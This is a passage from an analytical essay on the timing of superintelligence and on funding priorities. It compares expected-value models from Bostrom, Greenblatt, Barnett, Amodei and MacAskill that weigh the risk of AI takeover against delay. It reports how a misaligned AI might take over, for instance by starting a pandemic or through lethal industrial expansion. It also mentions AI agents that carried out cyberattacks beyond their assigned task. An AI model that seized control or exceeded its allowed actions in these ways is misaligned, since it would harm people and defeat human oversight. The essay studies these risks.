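To turn this into a number of years, we can adapt a model that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, built for a different purpose. Let *h* be the annual chance of total extinction from other causes, and let *s* be the rate at which safety work reduces *r*, the chance of takeover. Suppose that once people build advanced AI, the other causes of extinction stop mattering, whoever is in control. Waiting a little longer is then worthwhile as long as

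*s* × *r*(1 − *m*) > *h* × (1 − *r*(1 − *m*))

The left side is the expected loss from takeover that another year of safety work removes. The right side is the chance of extinction in that year times the value of the future it would destroy. Rearranging gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

*r* = *h* / ((*s* + *h*)(1 − *m*))

With *h* at 0.05% a year and *r* starting at 30%, the best delays in years are as follows.

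| Annual fall in takeover risk | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1/6 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 184 | 165 | 115 | 0 |
| 5% | 67 | 63 | 54 | 22 |
| 20% | 22 | 21 | 19 | 12 |

Raising *m* from 0 to 0.5 shortens the wait, but when risk falls by 5% or 20% a year, doubling or halving the speed of safety work changes the wait much more. At 1% a year, the effects are similar in size. At 5% a year, someone who values an AI civilisation at nine tenths of a human-directed one should still wait 22 years.

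The longest delays are hard to take literally because they assume that safety researchers could keep making progress at the same rate for decades without more advanced systems to study, and that someone could enforce the delay without doing harm. Most of the benefit also comes in the early years. If the remaining risk falls by 5% a year, it drops from 30% to 11% in the first 20 years and by about another ten percentage points in the next 43.

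### People alive today

Bostrom built the original model to find when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. On this person-affecting view, *m* doesn't affect the best launch time, because what an AI civilisation does with distant galaxies over the next billion years matters only if it affects someone alive now.

His simplest version compares launching immediately with never launching. He puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's annual chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average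 life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below 97%.

This limit depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted future years at 3%, one of the rates Bostrom uses, his formula would give a limit of 44% even with 1,400-year lives. With the same discounting, the limit would rise to 72% if life after the launch were twice as good as life now.

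Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let *d*₀ be the annual death rate before the launch, *d*₁ the rate after a successful one and *s* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch when the remaining risk of universal death has fallen to

(*d*₀ − *d*₁) / (*d*₀ + *s*)

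If every takeover killed everyone, people alive today would do best to launch once the risk fell to 32%, assuming *d*₀ is 1/40, *d*₁ is 1/1,400 and risk falls by 5% a year. The base case's risk is 30%, so they would launch at once. On the same assumptions about safety work, a total utilitarian with *m* at 1/6 would wait 63 years. The difference is so large because, for the total utilitarian, each year of waiting carries a 0.05% risk of losing the future to extinction, while people alive today face a 2.5% annual risk of dying before they can gain a long life.

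Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. He chose it to match a life expectancy of 40 years, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of the population. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age, so a constant rate places many deaths decades too early. Using the present rate instead changes the best delay considerably.

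| Annual fall in takeover risk | Best delay with 2.5% dying each year | Best delay with 0.78% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | none | 18 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 10 years |

The true figures are somewhat lower than those in the last column, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the correction changes the middle row from an immediate launch to a wait of more than a decade.

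Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. Safety work goes at a moderate pace until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then very fast for some weeks or months while they study that system. It stays fast for about another year and eventually becomes very slow. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases it is even worth speeding up early development to reach the productive period sooner.

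He also considers tests that give developers some information about how dangerous the system is. In his example, they start with no idea whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing it equals the risk that remains. The developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can identify a very dangerous system. They only help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

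### How many people a takeover would kill

These limits apply to the chance of dying, which may be much lower than the chance of takeover. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts changing someone's mind beyond recognition without their consent as killing them. He calls the estimates low-effort and very speculative.

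Greenblatt sees industrial growth as the largest danger. An AI that covered the Earth in factories might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. He gives this about a 15% chance of causing extinction and a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people. The seizure of power could itself be deadly, because an AI barely strong enough to win might start a pandemic to improve its odds. He guesses that this would kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial growth didn't wipe everyone out. He thinks AI systems are less likely to want people dead for its own sake, and gives that a 4% chance of causing extinction.

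Greenblatt's main reason for expecting survivors is that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. An AI that cared about people even slightly might be willing to use a billionth of its resources on shelters or on slowing down a little. It might also spare people because aliens or other distant agents would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that such a small motive exists and is enough.

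A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy, which an AI with only a slight preference for keeping humans alive would probably rather have. Greenblatt replied that he means an AI willing to give up that share, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Such decency in people is only weak evidence that AI systems would have it. The 70% figure therefore depends on training leaving some trace of that decency in an AI that was willing to seize power.

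How much survival changes Bostrom's limit also depends on how survivors would live. A misaligned AI might give them the same medicine that an aligned one would, or leave them to age as people do now. The table gives the highest risk of takeover at which launching immediately still raises average life expectancy.

| Share of people a takeover kills | 60-year lives, survivors benefit | 60-year lives, survivors don't | 1,400-year lives, survivors benefit | 1,400-year lives, survivors don't |
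|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 33% | 97% | 97% |
| 90% | 37% | 36% | any | 97% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | any | 99% |
| 25% | any | 67% | any | 99% |

(The first two columns of limits assume that aligned AI would raise life expectancy to 60 years, the last two to 1,400.)

Bostrom says that the tolerable risk of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since many people might survive it. That follows only if the survivors also gain a good deal. If a takeover were certain and killed half the population, average life expectancy would be unchanged if survivors lived another 80 years, twice what they can expect now.

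Fewer deaths from a takeover also shorten the best delay. If a takeover kills half the people alive and gives the rest 1,400-year lives, the 18-year wait in the earlier table falls to about 4 years, and the 10-year wait falls to 7.

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about fatalities from an AI takeover should change what people do on typical worldviews, since a takeover would ruin most of the long-term future either way. He is right about anyone who cares mainly about that future and has a low *m*. But on a strictly person-affecting view, the ranking of interventions depends on fatality estimates much as it depends on *m* for a total utilitarian.

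### Objections to counting only life expectancy

Many readers thought Bostrom had left out most of what people care about. Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis counts only people who already exist, and mostly counts their well-being instead of their preferences. He thinks an ordinary person offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would more likely be baffled than tempted. Even if people are confused about their own interests, he considers it a bad kind of paternalism to expose them to a 95% risk of death for their own good.

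Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. This doesn't account for people who care about generations not yet born. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out its implications separately, as he had done for the long-term view in several earlier papers.

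Häggström anticipated a defence of this kind and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He worries that policymakers will take the calculation as a recommendation. The paper says repeatedly that it doesn't support any particular policy, but it also condenses its findings into practical advice, and a hurried reader could easily remember only its comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal disease.

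Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. A commenter suggested a version of the model in which people give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own lifespan do best to launch after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32% and average life expectancy is about 774 years. People willing to accept 697 years could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

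Another critic compared two bargains. In one, AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400-year lives. In the other, AI is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest those long lives. Average life expectancy is the same in both, but the second bargain is certain to leave survivors, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it. Yet nearly everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, not an acceptable level of risk, and that his later models include other considerations. He also thought that deliberately killing a random group might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second bargain makes people's fates extremely unequal. Those distinctions are reasonable, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't determine when to launch.

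The model also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one person in a hundred did, the limit would be about 25%. Everyone else would be taking the risk for that small group's benefit. Bostrom treats who benefits as outside the scope of his paper, though he considers how people's interests in timing differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours speed, provided they would be among those who benefit.

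Some outcomes could also be worse than death. A commenter feared that people who controlled a nearly aligned AI would use it to dominate everyone else forever. If one takeover in 20 kept everyone alive for 1,400 years in lives five times as bad as the good ones are good, and the other 19 killed everyone, the 97% limit would fall to 78%. The limit would still be high because the good outcome lasts so long, but more frequent or more intense suffering would lower it further.

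Several readers asked Bostrom why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Ordinary research might slow ageing, and cryonics might preserve people at very low temperatures after death until they can be revived. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a later launch better for people alive now. He doubted that enough people would use cryonics. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, and took this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. His paper calculates what would happen if death rates fell sharply, but doesn't estimate how likely that is without superintelligence. For people in their twenties and thirties, that probability could matter more than any other number in the model.

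Häggström's objection about consent is separate from these calculations. He accepts that asking every person on Earth for consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

### Barnett's three perspectives

In his 2024 essay, Barnett also explains why he doubts that a long pause would be good. He compares alignment work and delay from three moral perspectives.

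| Perspective | Alignment work | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses a non-negligible risk to the species |
| Helping people who exist now | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below about one in three |

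From the first perspective, delay would achieve little because Barnett expects the AI civilisation to be about as good as the human one. From the third, delay could prevent a disaster, but people would lose years of health and wealth while they waited. Only someone who prioritises the survival of the species can regard those losses as small no matter how long the pause lasts. Barnett rejects that priority. He accepts that a brief pause would help people alive today if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

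The figure of one in three comes from the economist Chad Jones. In one of his models, greater wealth alone can justify that much risk of extinction. In others, where extra wealth quickly stops adding to well-being, people should accept far less risk, unless AI also helps them live longer. Barnett notes that most of us already accept a lifetime risk above 1% of dying in a car accident for the convenience of driving. But drivers don't risk the lives of everyone on Earth, and they can often travel some other way.

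The first row of the table depends entirely on *m*. With *m* at 1/6, alignment is clearly valuable to a total utilitarian, and a delay like the one in the base case adds 0.0175 to expected value. So Barnett's claim that a long pause is clearly good from only one perspective holds only if *m* is close to 1 or the pause would add a lot of risk.

Greenblatt's estimates also affect the other two rows. If a quarter of takeovers kill every human, the base case's 28.5% risk of takeover includes a 7% risk of human extinction, so someone who cares only about the survival of the species has much less to fear from AI than the risk of takeover suggests. If an average takeover kills half of the people alive, each person's chance of dying in one is about 14%, well below one in three. Barnett could therefore accept the base case's risk of takeover and still oppose a long pause for the sake of people alive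 today.

### How a pause could backfire

The calculations so far assume that a delay reduces the risk of takeover. Bostrom lists many ways in which it might not. Research might move to secret projects, less careful companies or less cooperative countries. A ban with an exception for national security could move it into the military. If computers and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. An early pause that seemed pointless afterwards could make people unwilling to accept a later one when it mattered. (A commenter thought this last worry would have been fair in 2023 but was out of date by 2026.)

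Suppose a delay removes three percentage points of takeover risk if it works and adds three if it backfires, and adds one point of extinction risk either way. At *m* = 1/6, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of backfiring is below 35%. The limit is 38% at *m* = 0 and 22% at *m* = 0.5. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even with quite a high chance of backfiring, but the acceptable chance is lower when *m* is high.

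A pause could also make human-directed futures worse. Bostrom worries that enforcing one would require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. At *m* = 1/6, lowering the average value of human-directed futures by about 2.5% would cancel the gain from the delay. The method of slowing down may therefore matter as much as the length of the delay. Bostrom most favours having the leading developer use its head start for extra safety work. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, although he thinks current leads last only a few months. Government bans can last longer but carry more risk of totalitarian control, and a strictly enforced global ban might become permanent.

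### Calls for slower development in 2026

Recent calls to slow AI development have relied mostly on harms that don't depend on the value of an AI civilisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent these harms can keep up.

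Amodei's reasons for urgency are also mostly near-term. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that two developments changed his mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and AI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

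Someone who thinks *m* is 1 can accept nearly all of this. A bioterrorist attack kills people whether or not an AI civilisation would be valuable, and hijacked computers do economic damage in the near term. Even loss of control is bad for people alive today if it puts their lives at risk. Someone with this view might support a year or two of delay for the same reasons they would support aircraft safety rules.

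How much a delay must reduce the chance of AI takeover to be worthwhile depends on whose lives count. At the present death rate, a two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths if superintelligence could otherwise have saved nearly everyone. If a takeover would kill half of the people alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of takeover by about 3.1 percentage points to save as many. For a total utilitarian with *m* at 1/6, the main drawback is the 0.1 points of extinction risk that two years might add, and a reduction of about 0.09 points in the chance of takeover would make up for it. The required reduction is therefore roughly 34 times as large on the person-affecting view. If AI would have saved far fewer people, because new medicines came slowly or never reached most patients, the gap would be smaller.

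Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and on how societies govern them. According to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. This concern is about who would direct a human-directed future, so it affects the value that the model sets at 1, not the value *m*.

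In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks this is too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

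Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how fast alignment research can progress and what China would do, and neither argument depends on *m*. *m* becomes important once the risk has fallen and someone has to decide whether it is low enough. In the timing model with risk falling by 5% a year, a total utilitarian would wait until the risk was about 1% if *m* is 0, or about 10% if *m* is 0.9. Someone who cared only about people alive today would wait until it was about 12% if every takeover killed everyone, or 24% if half of people survived and shared the benefits.

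## Ranking all the options together

To choose what to fund, a funder needs to estimate how far the same sum of money would move each quantity, as well as the gain per percentage point, because a point of one kind may cost far more than a point of another. The table compares five hypothetical ways of spending $10 million. Their effects are invented, and the gains are in millionths of the value of a human-directed future.

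| What $10 million buys | *m* = −0.5 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1/6 | *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points less risk of total extinction | 55 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| 0.01 points of probability moved from takeover to human direction | 150 | 100 | 83 | 50 |
| A rise of 0.0003 in *m* | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Human-directed futures that are 0.01% better | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| A 0.5% chance of winning a delay in AI development | 198 | 115 | 88 | 33 |

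(The delay is the one that moves three points of probability from takeover to human direction and adds one point of extinction risk.)

At *m* = 1/6, the best project is only about 30% better than the worst. If the campaign for a delay had half the assumed chance of success, it would fall from first to last in that column. It also falls from first to last if *m* rises from 0 to 0.5. So the funder needs good estimates of both *m* and what the money would achieve.

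Few people can estimate directly what $10 million would achieve. A common method is to multiply three quantities that are easier to think about:

good per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. An extra $1 million increases a $5 million field by 20% and a $500 million field by 0.2%. If the two problems have the same scale, the money does more good in the small field unless its problem is more than 100 times less tractable.

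### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell apply this method in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). They compare work on Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, with work on Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid one. In their example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of a best feasible future. Raising Surviving by one percentage point would increase this to 8.1%, while raising Flourishing by one percentage point would increase it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large.

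The difference is larger if we cut the risk to survival and the shortfall in Flourishing by the same proportion. Cutting the risk by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, raises the value of the future by 0.02 percentage points. Cutting the shortfall by a hundredth, from 90 points to 89.1, raises it by 0.72 points, or 36 times as much. The multipliers vary enormously across the estimates the researchers find reasonable.

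| Surviving | Flourishing | Value of a point of Flourishing relative to a point of Surviving | Value of a 1% cut in the Flourishing shortfall relative to a 1% cut in survival risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher figures and put the difference in scale at about 100. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel, though together they could favour either side by a factor of ten. Flourishing would then be 10 to 1,000 times as good a use of money as Surviving if the difference in scale is 100, and 0.19 to 19 times as good if it is 1.9. They conclude only that Flourishing is at least comparable in priority to Surviving, which is more cautious than their central figures suggest.

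*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* goes further and claims that extra work on improving good futures does more good than extra work on reducing existential risk. Its main argument is that most future value is lost through failing to reach a near-best future, and that almost nobody is trying to reach one. The first premise is about scale and the second is about neglectedness, so the conclusion also depends on tractability.

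MacAskill and Trammell think their case is most likely to fail on tractability. A foundation can pay for protective equipment or alignment research without anyone's permission, but rights for AI systems and rules for dividing up space need laws, probably international ones. People who benefit from owning AI systems may oppose those laws. Some of the work may also come too late, because new fields take years to build and superintelligence could arrive first.

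On the other hand, a problem has to be very unusual to be hopeless. Suppose doubling the money spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, the same progress would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the money. MacAskill and Trammell put more weight on the history of AI safety, which they once thought almost impossible to work on. Early research and new organisations gave people something useful to do, and MacAskill and Trammell expect the same to happen with Flourishing.

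The multiplier of eight doesn't account for how hard each improvement is to achieve. The model multiplies Surviving by Flourishing, so doubling either one doubles the value of the future. Going from 10% to 11% increases Flourishing by a tenth, while going from 80% to 81% increases Surviving by only an eightieth. The point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much because it is a proportionally larger improvement, which may well be harder to achieve.

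This matters for an objection in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review of the series. The review notes that if hundreds of factors multiply together to give the value of the future, an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Work on Flourishing could then be astronomically more important than work on survival, even if it were extremely intractable. But a project that doubled Flourishing from that level would do no more good than one that doubled the chance of survival, and closing 1% of the gap to a near-best future would mean making the future 10¹⁸ times better. The gap therefore becomes a worse guide to what a project could achieve as it grows.

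The same reviewer accepts that events this century could have lasting effects but sees no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. This is a stronger objection, because a project that is almost as likely to do harm as good has little expected benefit.

The reviewer also objects that the series overlooks futures worse than extinction. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, concedes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the essays leave these futures out. He says that he and MacAskill wanted to focus the argument, and that they don't consider such futures unimportant or very unlikely. In a footnote to *Supplement*, a forum edition of the paper with Trammell, MacAskill (2026) says that s-risks affect Flourishing. In this scheme, an organisation trying to prevent astronomical suffering is therefore working on Flourishing.

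Supporters of Flourishing often have such moral disasters in mind. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, expects more of the future's value to be lost to moral errors than to extinction. Nearly every past society committed atrocities it failed to recognise, and ours raises tens of billions of animals in terrible conditions. A richer civilisation could make similar mistakes with digital minds on a much larger scale. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason to doubt that survival guarantees a good future, but it also makes survival less valuable, and a funder should adjust for both.

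### The case against Maxipok

Someone who follows Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would skip the comparison with Flourishing. MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* gives an example where the rule recommends the worse option. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a future without extinction or authoritarian control is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, yet Maxipok favours the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

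The full Forethought paper divides the effect of an action into two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe happens. The world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Maxipok would be a safe rule if trajectory impacts were always small, as they would be if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless.

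One reason to expect this is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another reason is that there might be a low limit on how good a future can be, so that a hundred billion happy people would come close to the best possible one. But the badness of suffering doesn't seem to be limited in the same way. Civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems, and if one happy solar system were nearly as good as things could get, even a tiny chance of turning all of them into places of torment would make survival bad in expectation.

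The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, in which case a civilisation that doesn't find it wastes almost everything. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about that, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If a group that uses resources in the best way controls 30% of them, the future has at least 30% of its possible value. Slightly increasing that group's share would improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe.

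Some commenters on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* defended Maxipok. One thought a division of territory among a vast number of groups would support the rule, because the average across so many territories would be hard to influence and the main task would be to survive until the division. Another said Maxipok is a rule of thumb, which can sometimes be wrong and still be better than its rivals. This commenter wanted practical guidance on finding better actions, and an argument that looking for them would do more good than following Maxipok. A third thought rival governments could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to make permanent.

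These are good reasons to keep Maxipok for diplomacy and quick decisions, but they don't help much with misaligned AI. The commenter who called it a rule of thumb suggested the weaker claim that most things that could be locked in and lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. A takeover with an *m* of 1/6 leaves about 17%, so it wouldn't count as one. If a takeover does count as a catastrophe, making it less bad has neither existential nor trajectory impact, because the calculation gives every catastrophe a value of zero.

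### Adding takeover outcomes to the model

A third term solves this problem. Let *h* be the value of the average human-directed future and *t* the value of the average takeover, both as shares of a best feasible future. In the base case,

EV = 0.665 × *h* + 0.285 × *t* + 0.05 × 0

where the last term is total extinction. Suppose that *h* is 10%, so that *t* is 0 if *m* is 0 and about 1.7% if *m* is 1/6. A point of value here means one percentage point of the value of a best feasible future.

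| Change | Gain at *m* = 0 | Gain at *m* = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| One point of value in human-directed futures | 0.00665 | 0.00665 |
| One point of value in takeover outcomes | 0.00285 | 0.00285 |
| One point of probability moved from takeover to human direction | 0.00100 | 0.00083 |
| One point of probability moved out of total extinction | 0.00070 | 0.00075 |

The order of the table is not an order of priority, because a single point can be very hard to gain. In human-directed futures, a point of value means raising *h* from 10% to 11%. This could be done by making a tenth of these futures twice as good, or by turning about 1.1% of them from average futures into best feasible ones. Either would be an extraordinary achievement for any organisation.

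Raising the value of takeover outcomes by a point is at least as ambitious. At *m* = 0, it would require making a tenth of all takeovers as good as the average human-directed future. That would gain exactly as much as preventing a tenth of all takeovers, which would lower the probability of takeover by 2.85 points. The second row is larger than the third only because its unit is larger.

The table is still useful for comparing costs. At *m* = 1/6, raising the value of takeover outcomes by one point is worth as much as moving 3.4 points of probability from takeover to human direction. A backup plan is therefore the better investment if it can raise *t* by a point for less than 3.4 times the cost of preventing a point of takeover. For improvements to human-directed futures, the limit is about eight times that cost.

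Those limits depend on *h*. At *m* = 0, if human-directed futures were worth 50% of the best feasible future, a point of takeover prevention would gain 0.005, and a point of value in human-directed futures would gain only 1.3 times as much. If they were worth 1%, a point of value in them would gain 66 times as much as a point of takeover prevention, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the value of every human-directed future. A funder who finds it hard to guess *h* can instead estimate the percentage by which a project would improve human-directed futures. Making all of them 1% better is worth about 0.67 points of takeover prevention at *m* = 0 and 0.80 at *m* = 1/6, whatever *h* is.

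Many projects have several of these effects. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends more work on value alignment, which means making an AI want to do good as well as making it accept correction. If humans keep control, an AI with good character could give them better advice, as honest advisers do for a president. If they lose control, the same character could make the takeover less bad. But he accepts that this work may conflict with corrigibility. The total gain from such a project is

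gain = Δ*p* × (*h* − *t*) + P(human-directed) × Δ*h* + P(takeover) × Δ*t*

Here Δ*p* is how much probability the project shifts from takeover to human direction, and it is negative if the project makes takeover more likely. Δ*h* and Δ*t* are the changes in the value of human-directed futures and takeover futures. The probabilities are those after the project, because making takeover less bad adds value only if takeover still happens.

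### When people disagree about values

Two people who disagree about *m* because they expect different things from AI systems can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If they disagree because one gives much more weight to suffering, they have to decide how to compare their units of value before they can average.

Suppose a funder gives equal credence to two views, one on which takeover is worth 1/6 and a suffering-focused one on which it is worth −8. Both views score extinction at 0 and a human-directed future at 1, so the simple average for takeover is −3.9. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and a human-directed future matters equally on both views. The funder could instead assume that the gap between the best and worst of the three outcomes is the same size on both views. The suffering-focused view's values must then be divided by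 nine, and the average *m* becomes −0.65.

If *m* is −3.9, reducing the probability of total extinction by one percentage point loses 0.475% of the value of a human-directed future. If *m* is −0.65, the same reduction gains 0.505%. The funder's decision about asteroid deflection would therefore depend on which of the two scaling methods they chose, even with the same forecasts and ethical views.

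In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi list several methods of this kind. Some set the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, or between one of those and zero, to the same size on every view. Others equalise the variance of value, or the importance of a particular event such as stubbing a toe. Philosophers haven't agreed on the right method, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. Some of the methods also give enormous weight to whichever view has the highest stakes. Someone who takes seriously the idea that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses should probably also give some credence to its being 100,000 or 10 billion times better. If credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the most extreme view determines every decision.

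A funder can often avoid the problem by checking each view separately. Preventing takeover is good whether *m* is 1/6 or −8, and on both views it adds more value per point than preventing extinction. If alignment and asteroid deflection cost the same per point, the funder can therefore choose alignment without deciding how the views compare. Asteroid deflection is good if *m* is 1/6 but harmful if *m* is −8, so funding it would mean choosing between the views or arranging a compromise.

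Even people who agree about *m* could mean different things by a good future. Moorhouse describes some who want the future to stay recognisably human and others who think a great future must be radically different from the present. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes, so they could fund much of the same safety work now. They would disagree more about what to do afterwards, though he thinks they might be able to compromise.

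If the ranking changes within the range of plausible values, a funder should next ask how much better the right choice would be. In the table of $10 million projects, alignment and the backup plan are equally good at an *m* of about 0.145. A funder who thinks *m* is between 0.3 and 0.5 should therefore prefer the backup plan. One who thinks it is between 0 and 0.3 doesn't know which is better, but the wrong choice would lose at most about 16 millionths of the value of a human-directed future. If the backup plan's effect could be five times larger or smaller than assumed, its gain could be anywhere from 17 to 428 millionths of that value. This funder should pay for a trial of the backup plan before paying for more research on *m*.

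### Common errors

A funder can make mistakes by changing the zero or the unit partway through a calculation. In the earlier example with aliens, a funder who forgot that extinction is worth 0.35 would credit asteroid deflection with 0.75 per point instead of 0.40. Changing the unit can cause an even larger error. Preventing a point of takeover at *m* = 0 gains 0.01 if the unit is a human-directed future, but 0.001 if the unit is a best feasible future worth ten times as much. A funder who compared the 0.01 with the three-term model's 0.00665, which is measured in the larger unit, would rank the two gains in the wrong order.

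Another error is to treat human extinction caused by AI as total extinction. On Greenblatt's guesses, the base case includes a 7% chance that AI kills every human, which is already counted in the 28.5% for takeover. If a funder also adds it to the 5% for total extinction, the probabilities add up to 107%. If they fix the sum by subtracting the 7% from takeover, they value an AI civilisation that has killed all humans the same as an empty universe. In a forum comment, MacAskill corrected someone who had made the reverse mistake of inferring an 80% chance of survival from a 20% existential risk, since an existential catastrophe can leave humans alive.

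People can also count the same benefit under two headings. If every takeover leads to a future worth a sixth as much as a human-directed one, takeovers count as survival in MacAskill and Trammell's scheme. Reducing the probability of takeover by one percentage point then raises the average value of surviving futures, which adds 0.00083 to the value of the future. A funder who records this as a gain in Flourishing, and then adds 0.00083 for preventing takeover, has counted the same gain twice. An alignment project that prevents some takeovers and makes the remaining ones less bad should get credit for both effects, because they happen in different futures.

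Finally, showing that an AI civilisation would have positive value does not show that it would be nearly as good as ours, though people sometimes make that inference. Suppose someone shows convincingly that AI systems would be conscious and mostly content, and that this makes *m* 0.05. Preventing takeover would still gain 95% as much as if takeover were worth nothing.

A similar mistake is to call a future worthless because it falls far short of the best one. Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be wildly better than the world today. Losing such a future to a misaligned AI may or may not be a small loss, depending on what else people could realistically have achieved.
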